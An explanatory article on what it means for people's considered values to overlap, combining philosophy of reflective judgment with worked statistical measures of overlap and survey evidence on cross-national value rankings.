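# How much people's considered values overlap, and how the overlap can be measured

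## What does it mean for people's considered values to overlap?

People's considered values overlap to the extent that they would care about the same things, for their own sake, after careful thought and with good information. Psychologists study this by asking many people what matters to them, and philosophers by asking what careful thought would involve and where it would lead. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, a comparison of 63 nations, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) remarked that researchers, themselves included, had long concentrated almost exclusively on how values differ.

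"Overlap" can mean several things, and an example helps to separate them. Ruth and Daniel are the executors of a friend's will, which leaves them to decide what happens to her house. Neither stands to inherit, and both value freedom, family and fairness. They could keep the house as a common home for the friend's grandchildren, which would hold the family together but tie up everyone's money. They could also sell it and either give each grandchild an equal share to spend as they like or give most of the money to the grandchildren who have least. Ruth would sell the house and divide the money equally, while Daniel would keep the house.

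### Values, means and beliefs

Psychologists use "value" to mean a goal that a person finds desirable in general, not only on one occasion. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic values underlies surveys in dozens of countries, lists six features. Values are beliefs tied to feelings. They refer to goals that motivate action, and they apply across situations, unlike norms and attitudes. They serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. Each person ranks them by importance, and this ranking guides what the person does, because almost any act serves some values at the expense of others. Ruth's attachment to freedom is a value because she would also apply it to a question about schooling or marriage, whereas her wish to sell this house concerns a single decision. Schwartz adds that people are seldom aware of their values until a decision brings two of them into conflict.

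A person may value something for its own sake, which philosophers call intrinsic value, or as a means to something else, which they call instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Asked why it is good to help people in need, someone might answer that it is good for their needs to be met. Asked why that is good, they might say that it gives those people pleasure. When the only answer left is "it just is", the questions have reached something with intrinsic value. The philosopher William Frankena compiled a long list of candidates, including life, knowledge, beauty, love and friendship, freedom, and the just distribution of goods. He was asking what really is good for its own sake, whereas the question of overlap is about what people value for its own sake. That is a fact about people,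 but the same chain of questions can uncover it.

The distinction between valuing something for itself and valuing it for its effects matters to any count of shared values. Suppose Ruth cares about fairness only because unequal bequests make heirs quarrel, while Daniel cares about it for itself. They would give the same answer to a survey question about fairness, but only Daniel would still care about it if the heirs were too good-natured to quarrel.

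Many apparent conflicts of values are partly disputes about facts. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief, in which two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, in which they have wants or plans that cannot all be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his examples. Two people want to dine together, but one wants to go somewhere with music and the other somewhere quiet. A mother does not want her son to play football because it is dangerous; he agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway. A wage dispute usually involves both kinds of disagreement, because the union and the company want different wages and may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen. Similarly, Daniel may expect the grandchildren to gather at the house every summer while Ruth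 expects it to stand empty. Better information could then resolve the executors' disagreement without changing their values. If they agree about the summers and still want different things, their values differ.

### What makes a value considered

Considered values are what a person cares about for its own sake after careful, informed reflection. The usage follows the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted moral theory to start from judgments that people make under good conditions. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) sets conditions like those for a judge in court. The person must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a hearing, and must feel certain of the result. Rawls also required that competent people at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way. If a third of them decided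 one way, a third the opposite way, and the rest could not say, none of their judgments counted as considered.

A study of how far people agree cannot use that last requirement, because it makes considered judgments agree by definition. Rawls's later book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), does not include it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the book's conditions for considered judgments are that people are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, want to decide rightly, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer.

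Such judgments are only the starting point of the method that Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person looks for general principles that would account for their judgments and, where the two conflict, revises one or the other until they fit. Daniel might begin with the judgment that a family house should stay in the family, and with the principle that heirs who have equal claims should benefit equally. Then he notices that only the grandchildren who live nearby would use the house. He can qualify the principle or change his mind about the house, and either change may affect other things he believes. Rawls favoured a "wide" version of the method, though he doubted that anyone could ever complete it. In that version, Daniel would also have to weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and other sciences.

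Nothing in the method guarantees that two people will end up with the same values. Critics object that a procedure that can justify conflicting conclusions seems to justify neither. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that we should find where the two people's reasoning diverged and ask which of them decided better there; if neither went wrong, both views may be equally justified. Either way, there is something to measure because people can end up with different values. If people who started far apart reached the same values by reflecting, that would be convergence, and only evidence or argument can show whether it happens. Rawls even allowed that one person might reach different equilibria depending on how their reflection went. In that case, a person's considered values are a range rather than a single point, and any figure for the overlap between two people is imprecise too.

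Considered values can also be pictured as the advice of a better informed self. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances and no faults of reasoning, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the improved man would want his ordinary self to want, which can differ from what he wants for himself. For example, someone who already knows everything has no use for more knowledge, but Lonnie does. Philosophers call this kind of imagined improvement an idealisation, and they dispute which improvements to include. Lonnie's case is easy because his underlying aim, to feel better, stays the same and only the means change. It is much harder to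 say whether full information would also change what people want for its own sake.

### The same list, ranking, weights or choice

Suppose Ruth and Daniel have both finished reflecting and agree on all the facts and on how well each plan would serve each value, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each then divides 100 points of importance among the three values. Ruth gives 50 to freedom, 30 to family and 20 to fairness, while Daniel gives 20 to freedom, 50 to family and 30 to fairness. A plan's worth to each person is the average of its three scores, weighted by that person's points.

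| Plan | Freedom | Family | Fairness | Worth to Ruth | Worth to Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the house | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Sell and divide equally | 9 | 2 | 6 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Sell and give by need | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

If overlap means having the same list of values, Ruth and Daniel overlap completely. This kind of overlap is easy to achieve, because Frankena's list is so broad that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost any philosopher who has addressed the question will find their answer on it.

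If overlap means ranking values in the same order, Ruth's and Daniel's values don't overlap, because Ruth puts freedom first and Daniel puts family first. But people who share a ranking can still disagree about what to do with the house. Suppose a third executor, Miriam, ranks the three values exactly as Ruth does but gives them 36, 34 and 30 points. Her best plan is to give by need, which scores 5.9 against 5.7 for equal division. Ruth would do something different with the money, even though she and Miriam differ only in their weights.

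In this simple model, people who share both their weights and their beliefs will choose alike. The model leaves out people who refuse to trade one value against another at any rate, because points cannot represent them. But two people can choose alike and still differ in their weights or beliefs. Someone who gave 80 points to freedom and 10 to each of the other values would sell and divide equally, as Ruth would. And if the only alternative to keeping the house were letting the state take it, Ruth and Daniel would both keep it. Whether people choose alike therefore depends on the options as well as on the people, so a run of easy decisions can make two people look more alike than they are.

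### Self-regarding values

Some values refer to the person who holds them. Two parents may each want their own child to win a school's only scholarship. On a questionnaire, both would give their child's success the highest mark, and a researcher would record perfect agreement. But the parents have the same kind of value and opposed aims, so no outcome can satisfy them both. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant recalls that Francis I of France pledged to want whatever the Emperor Charles V wanted, when both wanted Milan for themselves. Kant was arguing against philosophers who thought that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal law because everyone has it. He answered that each person desires their own happiness, so a desire that everyone shares can still produce conflict.

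The executors avoided this difficulty because neither of them stood to inherit. If they had been heirs with households of their own, they could have given family identical points and still each claimed the house for their own household. A few of the values that psychologists measure involve rivalry by definition. Schwartz groups power and achievement together as "self-enhancement", the pursuit of one's own interests and of relative success and dominance over others. Two people who both rank power first can therefore conflict, because at most one of them can dominate the other.

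Rawls deliberately excluded personal stakes from considered judgments because he wanted judgments about justice. Considered values in the broader sense have to allow for personal stakes, since a parent may reflect for a lifetime and still want their own child, in particular, to do well.

### Three quantities

The overlap between people's values can mean any of three quantities. The first is the similarity of groups, which is how closely the spread of answers in one country, religion or generation matches the spread in another. The second is the agreement of individuals, which is how often two people drawn at random give the same answer or ranking, or how close their answers or rankings are. The third is the loss from someone else choosing based on their own values, which is how much worse the outcome is, by one person's own standard, than if that person had chosen it.

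Two groups can match perfectly while individuals agree only half the time. If two towns are each made up half of people like Ruth and half of people like Daniel, comparing the towns will show no difference, but two people drawn at random, whether from the same town or different ones, have only an even chance of ranking the three values alike. Real populations partly fit this pattern. Schwartz and Bardi found that in 83 per cent of their samples, the average ordering of ten broad values correlated at 0.80 or more with the worldwide ordering, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also observed that individuals have quite different priorities, within societies as well as across them.

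How much people lose when they disagree depends on the options available. If Ruth decides, the result is worth 4.6 to Daniel, about 75 per cent of the 6.1 he could have had by deciding himself. If Daniel decides, Ruth gets about 71 per cent of the value she could have had. Giving by need is neither executor's favourite, but it would leave Daniel with 93 per cent and Ruth with 87. People who disagree about what is best may therefore lose little by settling on a second choice. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, applies a similar distinction to the future of humanity. A mostly great future might come about if people widely converge on the right moral view and act on it, or if they converge only in part and then trade or compromise. The essay rates the route through compromise as the most likely.

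To measure any of these quantities, researchers would need to know what people value after reflection, but they mostly have only what people say when asked. Schwartz and Bardi's respondents rated more than fifty values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi argue that such ratings are more than lip service because they correlate with voting, choice of occupation, religious observance and much other behaviour in many countries. That is a good reason to think that people answer sincerely, but it gives no reason to think that they have reflected, since people can also vote according to values they have never examined.

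Analysing the reasons for a value can change a person's first answer without producing a considered one. *Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) tested whether people have reasons ready for their values. Participants who analysed their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values, unless the experimenters had given them supporting reasons. The new ratings were not clearly better. Among people who tend to adjust their behaviour to suit those around them, the new ratings predicted related attitudes less well than the original ones had.

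Luskin writes in *Deliberative Polling* that most citizens know little about politics and that, when they do discuss it, they talk to people like themselves. Ordinary polls record the opinions people hold under these conditions. *Considered Opinions*, a study of deliberative polls in Britain, describes a deliberative poll as an attempt to find out what the public would think if it thought harder and knew more.

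Anyone who treats survey answers as evidence of considered values has to argue that reflection would leave the answers roughly unchanged or move them in a known direction. Reflection could increase or reduce the overlap between people's answers. Better information should increase it when people disagree because some of them are misinformed, but thinking through a truism could reveal differences among people who had all repeated it.

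## How is overlap calculated from people's answers?

Researchers calculate overlap differently depending on whether people answer yes or no, mark a point on a scale, or rank values. The formulas use the answers as given, so the results describe considered values only as far as the answers do.

### A question with two answers

Suppose two equally large groups, P and Q, answer the question "Should heirs always receive equal shares?" In P, 90 per cent say yes and 10 per cent say no. In Q, 60 per cent say yes and 40 per cent say no.

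The overlap coefficient measures how much of the two groups' distributions coincides. It is the total obtained by taking the smaller of the two groups' percentages for each answer and adding them up. The smaller percentages are 60 for yes and 10 for no, so the overlap is 70 per cent, or 0.70. The other 30 per cent is the share of P that would have to switch from yes to no for the groups to match. *How do my distributions differ?* describes the coefficient on a continuous scale as the area under whichever of the two curves is lower at each point. The coefficient runs from 0, when the groups have no answers in common, to 1, when their distributions are identical.

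Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much a person's answer reveals about which group they belong to. It is calculated from the uncertainty of an answer, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For answers with probabilities p, the uncertainty is the sum of −p log₂ p. This is 0.47 bits in P, where the answer is fairly predictable, and 0.97 bits in Q. If the groups merged, 75 per cent would say yes, and the uncertainty would be 0.81 bits. The divergence is the merged group's uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of the two separate groups, or about 0.09 bits. For two equal groups, the maximum is one bit, reached when every answer identifies the person's group.

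The chance that two people agree is different from both of these numbers. Two members of P both say yes 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no 1 per cent of the time, so they agree 82 per cent of the time. Two members of Q agree 52 per cent of the time (36 per cent both yes, 16 per cent both no). A member of P and a member of Q agree 58 per cent of the time (54 per cent both yes, 4 per cent both no). A member of Q therefore agrees more often with a member of P than with another member of Q.

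This happens because P leans further in the direction that Q already leans. The 60 per cent of Q who say yes are more likely to agree with a member of P than with a fellow member of Q, and they outnumber the 40 per cent who are less likely to. Agreement between fellow members, averaged over the two groups, is 67 per cent, 9 points above agreement across the groups. On a yes/no question, this gap always equals the square of the difference between the groups' proportions of yes answers, here 0.3². It is therefore never negative, so the effect cannot occur in both groups at once.

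The same overlap can occur with quite different amounts of agreement. The overlap is 70 per cent in each of the first three rows of this table.

| Percentage saying yes in each group | Overlap | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Agreement within first group | Agreement within second group | Agreement across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 60 | 70% | 0.09 | 82% | 52% | 58% |
| 100 and 70 | 70% | 0.17 | 100% | 58% | 70% |
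| 65 and 35 | 70% | 0.07 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| 50 and 50 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When one group is unanimous, the divergence almost doubles, because anyone who says no must come from the other group. When 65 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other say yes, the majorities want opposite things, which cannot be seen from the overlap coefficient alone. The last row, like the earlier example of the two towns, has complete overlap but only an even chance that any two people agree.

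### Rating scales

Most surveys of values ask people for ratings, such as how important tradition is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. Psychologists usually compare two groups' ratings with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical member is from their own group's average. If the averages are half a standard deviation apart, d is 0.5.

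If both groups' ratings follow bell-shaped (normal) curves of equal spread, d determines the overlap. The curves cross halfway between the two averages, d/2 standard deviations from each. The shared area is made up of each curve's tail beyond that point. Each tail has an area of Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x, so the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2). *Not normal* gives this formula for what it calls the parametric version of the coefficient. A d of 0.2 gives an overlap of 92 per cent, 0.5 gives 80 per cent, and 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, gives 69 per cent.

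Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, multiply this overlap by 100 and call it the percentage of common responses. They introduced it because the usual statistics draw attention to differences. In their example, Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did, and with about 3,000 respondents the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000. Yet d was 0.51, and the groups shared 80 per cent of their responses. A significance test shows whether two averages differ, and in a large sample even a very small difference will be statistically significant.

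Graphs can have a similar effect. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people simulated data for two groups and asked how similar the groups were, from 0 to 100. For a d of 0.5, answers averaged 78 among people who saw two overlapping curves and 65 among people who saw bar charts of the averages. The researchers counted 80 as the correct answer, which assumes that similarity means overlap. Participants had no particular reason to accept that assumption, but the choice of graph still changed their impressions of identical data.

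The formula 2Φ(−d/2) fails when the curves are not bell-shaped. Suppose everyone in one group rates tradition 3 out of 5, while half of another group rates it 1 and half rates it 5. Both averages are 3, so d is zero and the formula gives an overlap of 100 per cent, although the groups have no answers in common. Counting the answers directly would give the true overlap of zero. Real survey answers seldom differ in such an extreme way. When Hanel and colleagues compared the formula with a count of common scores in the World Values Survey, a large international survey, the two results differed by only 2 percentage points on average.

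Overlap also depends on how varied each group is. If the members of each group nearly all give the same rating, a small gap between the groups leaves little overlap. Hanel and colleagues therefore add a measure called the absolute effect, which is the difference between the two groups' medians (their middle answers) as a percentage of the length of the scale:

absolute effect = 100 × (median of A − median of B) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

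India and Libya had the largest d of any two countries for trust in science, at 1.60, and their percentage of common responses was only 42. India's median was 6.33 and Libya's was 9.67 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the absolute effect was 37. Both medians were on the trusting side of the scale.

Hanel and colleagues call two groups more similar than different if the percentage of common responses is above 50 and the absolute effect is below 50. They call them more different than similar if both conditions are reversed, and leave the other cases, including India and Libya, undecided. These thresholds are conventions, and they make it hard for two groups to count as more different than similar. On a scale from 1 to 10, the groups' medians would have to be more than 4.5 points apart. Medians also discard much of the information in people's answers. For example, P and Q both have a median answer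 of yes, so their absolute effect is zero.

Wasserstein distance uses the whole distribution and accounts for how far apart the answers are. It is the smallest average distance that one group's answers would have to move to match the other's. Suppose everyone in one group calls tradition "very important" and everyone in another calls it "rather important", the next answer down on a four-point scale. The overlap is zero, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is one bit, and the Wasserstein distance is one step. If the second group had all said "not at all important" instead, the first two measures would be the same, but the Wasserstein distance would be three steps. For P and Q, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3, because 30 per cent of the answers would have to move one step.

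To use Wasserstein distance, a researcher has to decide how far apart the answers are. Treating every step on a rating scale as equal is an assumption, because people may see less difference between "rather" and "very" than between "not very" and "rather". For answers with no natural ranking, such as whether a government should put order, prices or free speech first, the researcher would have to invent the distances. The overlap coefficient and Jensen-Shannon divergence don't require distances between answers.

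### The share of variance between groups

Variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from the overall average. The between-group share of variance is the fraction that comes from differences between groups, and the rest comes from differences among the members of each group.

For two groups of equal size, d determines this share. If the standard deviation within each group is the unit, the variance within groups is 1. Each group's average is then d/2 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is d²/4. The share is d²/4 divided by the total variance, 1 + d²/4, which simplifies to d²/(d² + 4). A d of 0.5 gives 0.25/4.25, or about 6 per cent.

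So the same pair of groups can correctly be described as having a medium-sized difference, as overlapping by 80 per cent, or as having 94 per cent of the variance within groups. The 6 per cent of variance between groups looks small because variance uses squares, but the difference also looks small when individuals are compared. Two members of the same group would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, and two people from different groups by 1.20, so knowing that two people come from different groups tells you little about how far apart they are.

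The intraclass correlation is an estimate of this share from a sample, adjusted because group averages differ a little by chance. It is also the correlation between the answers of two people picked at random from the same group. A correlation of 0.06 means that the answers of people in the same group are only slightly more alike than those of people picked from the whole population.

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, adapted a measure from population genetics that works for any kind of answer. Geneticists use the fixation index to measure how separate two populations are. In the cultural version, survey questions take the place of locations in the genome, and answers take the place of gene variants. The index compares how often two people disagree when they come from the whole population with how often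 they disagree when they come from the same group:

fixation index = (disagreement in the whole population − average disagreement within groups) / disagreement in the whole population

If P and Q merge, 75 per cent of the combined population says yes, so two people drawn from it disagree 37.5 per cent of the time. Two members of P disagree 18 per cent of the time and two members of Q 48 per cent, an average of 33 per cent. The fixation index is the difference between 37.5 and 33, divided by 37.5, which is 0.12. This is also the between-group share of variance. Anyone repeating the calculation should check their formula, because the one Muthukrishna and colleagues print for categorical answers divides by the number of groups minus one and gives exactly double, 0.24, for two equal groups.

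The index uses the frequency of every answer, so it can show differences between groups whose averages match. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite Brazil and Turkey, which score 38 and 37 on a well-known individualism scale, although Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values.

Before calculating the index, however, the researchers merged "very important" with "rather important" and "not very important" with "not at all important". People in some countries are more likely than people in others to choose the ends of a scale, whatever the question, and the researchers wanted to keep this habit from being mistaken for a difference in values. But merging the answers also removes real differences of degree. If everyone in one country called tradition very important and everyone in another called it rather important, their raw answers would have an overlap of zero. The fixation index would also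 be zero, but on that index zero means that the countries are identical.

The between-group share of variance also depends on the sizes of the groups. With a d of 0.5, the share would fall from 6 per cent for two equal groups to about 2 per cent if one group made up only a tenth of the population, even if nobody's values changed. Because the share depends on the square of the gap between the groups, doubling a small gap roughly quadruples the share. Handley and Mathew's (2020) study of herding communities in Kenya, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, describes fixation indices of 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups as sizable. For a single bell-shaped trait and two equal groups, 0.215 would correspond to a d of about 1.05 and an overlap of 60 per cent.

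### Rankings

People may rate every value highly and still disagree about which should come first, so some researchers ask for rankings. Kendall's tau measures how similar two people's rankings are. It is the share of all pairs of values that they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Ruth, one of the executors in the earlier example, ranks freedom first, family second and fairness third. Daniel ranks family first, fairness second and freedom third. They agree that family comes before fairness but disagree about the other two pairs, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Ruth and Miriam have a tau of 1, although their different weights led them to choose different plans for the money. Tau also counts a swap at the top of a ranking the same as a swap at the bottom, even though people's first priorities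 usually affect their decisions more than their last.

Kendall's W extends the comparison to any number of people. It uses the total of the ranks each item receives. These totals are as far apart as possible if everyone agrees, and about equal if there is no general tendency. W is the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their average, divided by the largest possible value of that sum. For the three executors, freedom has a total of 5 (1 + 1 + 3), family 5 and fairness 8. The squared distances from the average of 6 add up to 6, and the largest possible sum is 18, so W is 0.33.

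W is zero when every possible ranking is equally common, and also when half the people hold one ranking and the other half hold its exact reverse, because in both cases every item has the same rank total. Yet in the first population most pairs of people agree about some things, while in the second any two people agree about everything or nothing. Averaging tau over all pairs of people doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since if the populations are large, the average is about zero in both.

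The agreement index has the same limitation. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the average, over all pairs of items, of the difference between the proportions of people who prefer each item in the pair. It is 1 if everyone agrees on every pair and 0 if every pair divides people evenly. For the executors, the differences are one third, one third and 1, so the index is 0.56. Faliszewski and colleagues found that most other indices in the literature were generalisations of this one, were closely correlated with it, or could take only a few values.

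*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a researcher who asks people only which of two items matters more, and adds up the replies, cannot tell a divided population from a mixed one. If half of the divided population ranks three items A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison comes out even, as it does in the mixed population. Asking which of the three items matters most can separate the two populations, because each item is the favourite of a third of the mixed population, while nobody in the divided one puts B first.

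Two other measures use this extra information to describe disagreement about a particular item. Rank variance is the average squared difference between the rank each person gives the item and the item's average rank. Divisiveness is based on comparing the item with each of the others in turn. Each comparison splits people into those who prefer the item and those who prefer the other one, and the gap between the item's average ranks in the two groups is calculated. The item's divisiveness is the average of these gaps. Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare the measures for one of 15 items, which could be tradition, in four populations that rank the other 14 at random.

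| How people rank the item | Agreement index | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rank equally common | 0 | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| Half first, half last | 0 | 49 | 14 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 0.12 | 9.3 | 14 |
| 19% first, 19% last, the rest in the middle | 0 | 18.7 | 5.3 |

Divisiveness measures how far apart the camps are regardless of their sizes, so it is as high when 5 per cent of people oppose everyone else as when the population is split in half. Rank variance is highest for the even split and low for the small minority, so it is the better guide to how many people are at odds. But suppose one population is spread evenly over all the ranks, and another has most people in the middle and a small camp at each end. Each measure gives the same result for both populations. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that the problem is general. However large the sets of items people choose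 from, two populations can make matching choices from sets up to that size but different choices from sets with one more item.

Full rankings avoid this problem but take people more effort. Ranking ten values by comparing two at a time takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Comparisons of pairs are enough if preferences have a known structure, for example if the items lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and everyone likes an item less the further it is from their favourite. But the researcher has to know the order of the items, and values such as freedom, family and fairness have no obvious order.

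Both of these measures describe one item at a time, so high divisiveness on several items doesn't show whether the same people oppose each other every time or the sides change from item to item. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) separates these two cases by defining diversity and polarisation for a population as a whole. A population is diverse if its members' votes differ and cover the range of possible votes, and polarised if it consists of two groups that agree internally and strongly disagree with each other. This definition of polarisation doesn't cover populations with three or more opposed groups, which the paper leaves for future work.

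### Combining many questions

Two groups can overlap heavily on each question but much less on all the questions taken together. Suppose d is 0.5 on each of ten questions, and that within each group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to the others. The questions can then be treated as axes at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between the groups' averages as the square root of 10 × 0.5², or 1.58 standard deviations. Using 1.58 as d in the overlap formula gives an overlap of 43 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on each question alone.

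The overlap shrinks because people must now share a whole pattern of answers. Many people lean slightly towards the other group on one question, but few do so on all ten. The same happens with yes/no questions. If 90 per cent of P and 60 per cent of Q said yes to each of ten independent questions, the overlap between the groups would fall from 70 per cent on one question to 24 per cent on all ten together. Individuals would still agree on each question as often as before. On average, one person from each group would give the same answer to 5.8 of the ten questions, and two members of Q would give the same answer to 5.2.

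Real answers are rarely independent, since people who value tradition, for example, often value obedience too. Statisticians allow for this with the Mahalanobis distance, D, whose formula appears in *Watch-wearing as a marker of conscientiousness*:

D = √(d′S⁻¹d)

Here d is the list of differences on the separate questions, S is the table of correlations between questions, and S⁻¹ is its inverse, which keeps the formula from counting shared information twice. If every pair of the ten questions had a correlation of 0.3, and one group scored higher on all ten, D would fall from 1.58 to 0.82 and the overlap would rise from 43 to 68 per cent.

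Correlations can also increase the measured distance between groups. Suppose tradition and obedience have a correlation of 0.5 within each of two groups. If one group scores half a standard deviation higher on both, D is 0.58. If it scores half a standard deviation higher on tradition but half lower on obedience, D is 1.0. The gap on each question is the same size in both cases, but D is larger in the second because people who score higher on one tend to score higher on the other, so a difference in opposite directions is more distinctive.

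Psychologists have disagreed about how much men's and women's personalities overlap. According to *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, Janet Hyde reviewed studies in which men and women differed by a d of 0.35 or less on most personality factors, which implies overlaps of more than 85 per cent. Del Giudice and colleagues replied in *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* that averaging such figures grossly underestimates the overall difference. They found a D of 1.49 for 15 factors taken together, and *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* puts the corresponding overlap at 30 per cent or less.

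The fall from 85 per cent to 30 is exaggerated because the two percentages use different definitions of overlap. The 85 per cent matches the overlap coefficient. The 30 per cent matches the shared area divided by all the area under either curve. The second measure is always lower than the first unless the overlap is complete or zero. On the overlap coefficient, a D of 1.49 gives about 46 per cent, which is still a large drop from 85.

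Researchers can average the overlap across questions to see how alike the groups are on a typical question, or combine the questions into a joint overlap to see how easy it is to tell the groups apart. The joint overlap approaches zero as more independent questions are added, if each one separates the groups even slightly, so a low figure may reflect a long questionnaire more than deep disagreement.

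### Guessing which group someone belongs to

The overlap coefficient also determines how well anyone could guess a person's group from their answers. If the groups are equally large, the best guess is whichever group gives the person's answer more often. For the question about heirs, that means guessing P for anyone who says yes and Q for anyone who says no. This is right for the 90 per cent of P who say yes and the 40 per cent of Q who say no, so the guess is right 65 per cent of the time overall.

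The general rule takes three steps. For each answer, the guess is right for the larger of the two groups' proportions, so the chance of success is half the sum of the larger proportions. The larger and smaller proportions together add up to 2, because each group's proportions add up to 1. The smaller proportions add up to the overlap, so the larger ones must add up to 2 minus the overlap. Half of that gives

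chance of a correct guess = 1 − overlap/2

The best guess about which of two groups a person belongs to is right half the time if the groups' answers overlap completely, and always right if they don't overlap at all. Using one question with a d of 0.5, the best guess is right 60 per cent of the time. Using ten such questions that are independent of each other, it is right 79 per cent of the time.

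The rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate joint overlap without assuming bell-shaped curves. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained a computer model to predict which of two countries a respondent to the World Values Survey came from, using equal numbers from each. They tested it on people whose answers were not in the training data. With ten questions about values, the model was right 73 per cent of the time for the United States and Japan, 75 per cent for the United States and China, and 82 per cent for Japan and China. The best possible model would be right at least as often, so, apart from sampling error, the overlap is at most 54, 50 and 36 per cent respectively.

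With up to 189 questions, the model distinguished Americans from people of another country 95.5 per cent of the time on average, and Chinese respondents 97.8 per cent of the time. The average overlap is therefore at most 9 per cent for Americans and 4.4 per cent for Chinese respondents. In the same wave of the survey, Hanel and colleagues found an average overlap of 84 per cent between countries on single variables. The two results are compatible because the 84 per cent figure is for a typical question, while the model used entire sets of answers.

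Accurately guessing which group people belong to is weak evidence that the groups' values conflict, because the model relies on whichever questions best separate them. In about half of the comparisons between the United States and another country, the most useful question was about signing petitions. In comparisons involving China, it was most often about belief in God. Signing a petition is an action, and belief in God is a belief about what exists, so people with the same intrinsic values could differ on both. Even with the ten questions about values, accuracy shows only how recognisable the groups' answers are. The model could be equally accurate if people in one country rated wealth slightly higher than people in another, with little variation within each country, or if people in the two countries wanted opposite things.

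## How alike are the values of different countries and groups?

On average, people in different countries rank broad values such as kindness and power very similarly. Countries differ much more in how their people judge particular conduct, such as divorce or homosexuality. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory of basic values and from the World Values Survey, which has covered 105 countries since 1981. All of the evidence consists of people's first answers, which may change on reflection.

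### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz derived his list of values from three universal requirements of human life: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. People express these requirements as goals, such as safety or independence, which Schwartz sorted into ten kinds. To check whether the list left anything out, researchers in 18 countries added as many as six values that mattered in their own culture. Schwartz and Bardi report that the added values correlated with values already on the list and revealed no missing kind of goal.

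The ten values form a circle, in which neighbours are easy to pursue together and opposites tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, because people who seek novelty often have to upset an established order. Benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others, lie opposite power and achievement. Hedonism falls between stimulation and achievement. Schwartz found much the same circle in nearly every country he studied, but people who find the same values hard to combine can still disagree about which matter most.

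Researchers measure the ten values mainly with two questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, described earlier, people rate more than fifty single values, such as honesty and wealth. The Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents mark how similar each person is to them. The World Values Survey has used a short version of this questionnaire, with one portrait for each value. A single portrait can match its value poorly. For example, benevolence means care for the people one is close to, but its portrait in the World Values Survey describes someone who wants to do good for society.

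### A common ranking

Schwartz and Bardi compared three sets of samples: members of the general population in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students in 54. The table shows how each set ranked the ten values on average.

| Value | Examples | General population | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | helpfulness, honesty, loyalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
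| Self-direction | freedom, creativity | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | equality, social justice | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | family security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | obedience, self-discipline | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | success, ambition | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | a varied life, daring | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | respect for tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | wealth, social power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

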